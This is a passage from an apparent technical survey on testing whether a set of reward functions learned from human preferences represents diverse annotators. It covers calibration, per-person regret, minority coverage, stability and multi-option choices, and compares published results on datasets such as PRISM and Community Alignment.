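| Always picks the first reply | same choice | changes | about half right |
| Reverses every answer | same choice | same choice | wrong |
| Holds a minority view | same choice | same choice | right |

These checks need a record of who gave each answer, so they can't be run on pooled comparisons. They also can't detect that someone interprets "helpful" unusually, because that person can still answer consistently.

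*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes grades that contradict the recorded preference, but keeps disagreement about how good or bad each response is. This is reasonable if one person supplied both the preference and the grades, but if two people did, it could remove a genuine disagreement between them.

### Testing a representative set

Even with good data, a single score cannot show that a set is representative. Five tests would cover the main ways the set can fail.

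To check calibration on unseen comparisons, the tester should hold out people as well as prompts, and correct for noise in the votes. If n people judge a pair and a share s prefers the first response, the noise adds s(1 − s)/(n − 1) to the squared error on average, so the tester can subtract that amount. This correction needs at least two votes per pair, so it can't be used with PRISM or HH-RLHF, which have only one. The set of reward functions should also outperform a baseline consisting of a majority reward function and its reverse.

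The regret of the best member measures how much a person loses by using the closest reward function in the set instead of their own. In practice, the tester can choose a member using some of a new person's answers and measure its accuracy on the rest. Using the same answers for both would overstate the accuracy of large sets. Among 100 reward functions that answer at random, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one matches nine or more of a person's ten answers. PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person leaves about nine for measuring accuracy, while Community Alignment's median of 67 leaves far more.

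Averages can hide a failure to cover small groups, so the tester should also report the regret of the worst-served people. The tester can also add a known minority of 1, 5 or 10 percent to the data and check whether any reward function in the set matches it. Testing stability requires rebuilding the set with different random seeds. Different sets can fit the same pooled comparisons equally well, so the tester should mainly check whether the new set leads to the same decision, for example under the max-min rule.

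The last test measures how well the set of reward functions predicts choices among three or more options. It can detect a set that matches every pairwise vote but combines people's preferences wrongly.

Published results cover only parts of this list.

| Test | Closest published result | Whose judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Halpern and colleagues' sets beat the best single deterministic function on unseen prompts | People in three datasets, reward models in the fourth |
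| Best member for each person | POPL's set had a suitable member for each of two groups | Simulated annotators |
| Small groups | SharedRep-RLHF raised the score of a 1 percent minority | Simulated groups, with membership known or inferred |
| Stability | Halpern and colleagues compared the members of a set, not sets from different seeds | Reward models' rankings |
| Three or more options | A correlated reward model, not a representative set, learned from three-way choices | Synthetic data and people's rankings of sushi, jokes and films |

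Only the calibration result in the table comes from testing a representative set on real people's judgments, and it lacks the comparison with a reversed majority function. LoRe and similar methods have predicted the choices of new people, which is close to the second test. But they fit new weights for each person, so their accuracy does not show that a small fixed set would serve those people well.

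*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on a related problem, judging which response suits a particular user. The two responses in each pair are of similar general quality, but only one meets that user's needs. Current reward models did poorly, and their scores predicted how well policies trained or selected with them would perform. No comparable benchmark for representative sets of reward functions appears to exist. The Community Alignment dataset could support one, since it records who answered, has many answers per person and asks for a choice among four responses. Some of its prompts were also judged by at least ten people each, though ten would still be too few to measure the preferences of a group making up 1 percent of the population on any single prompt.
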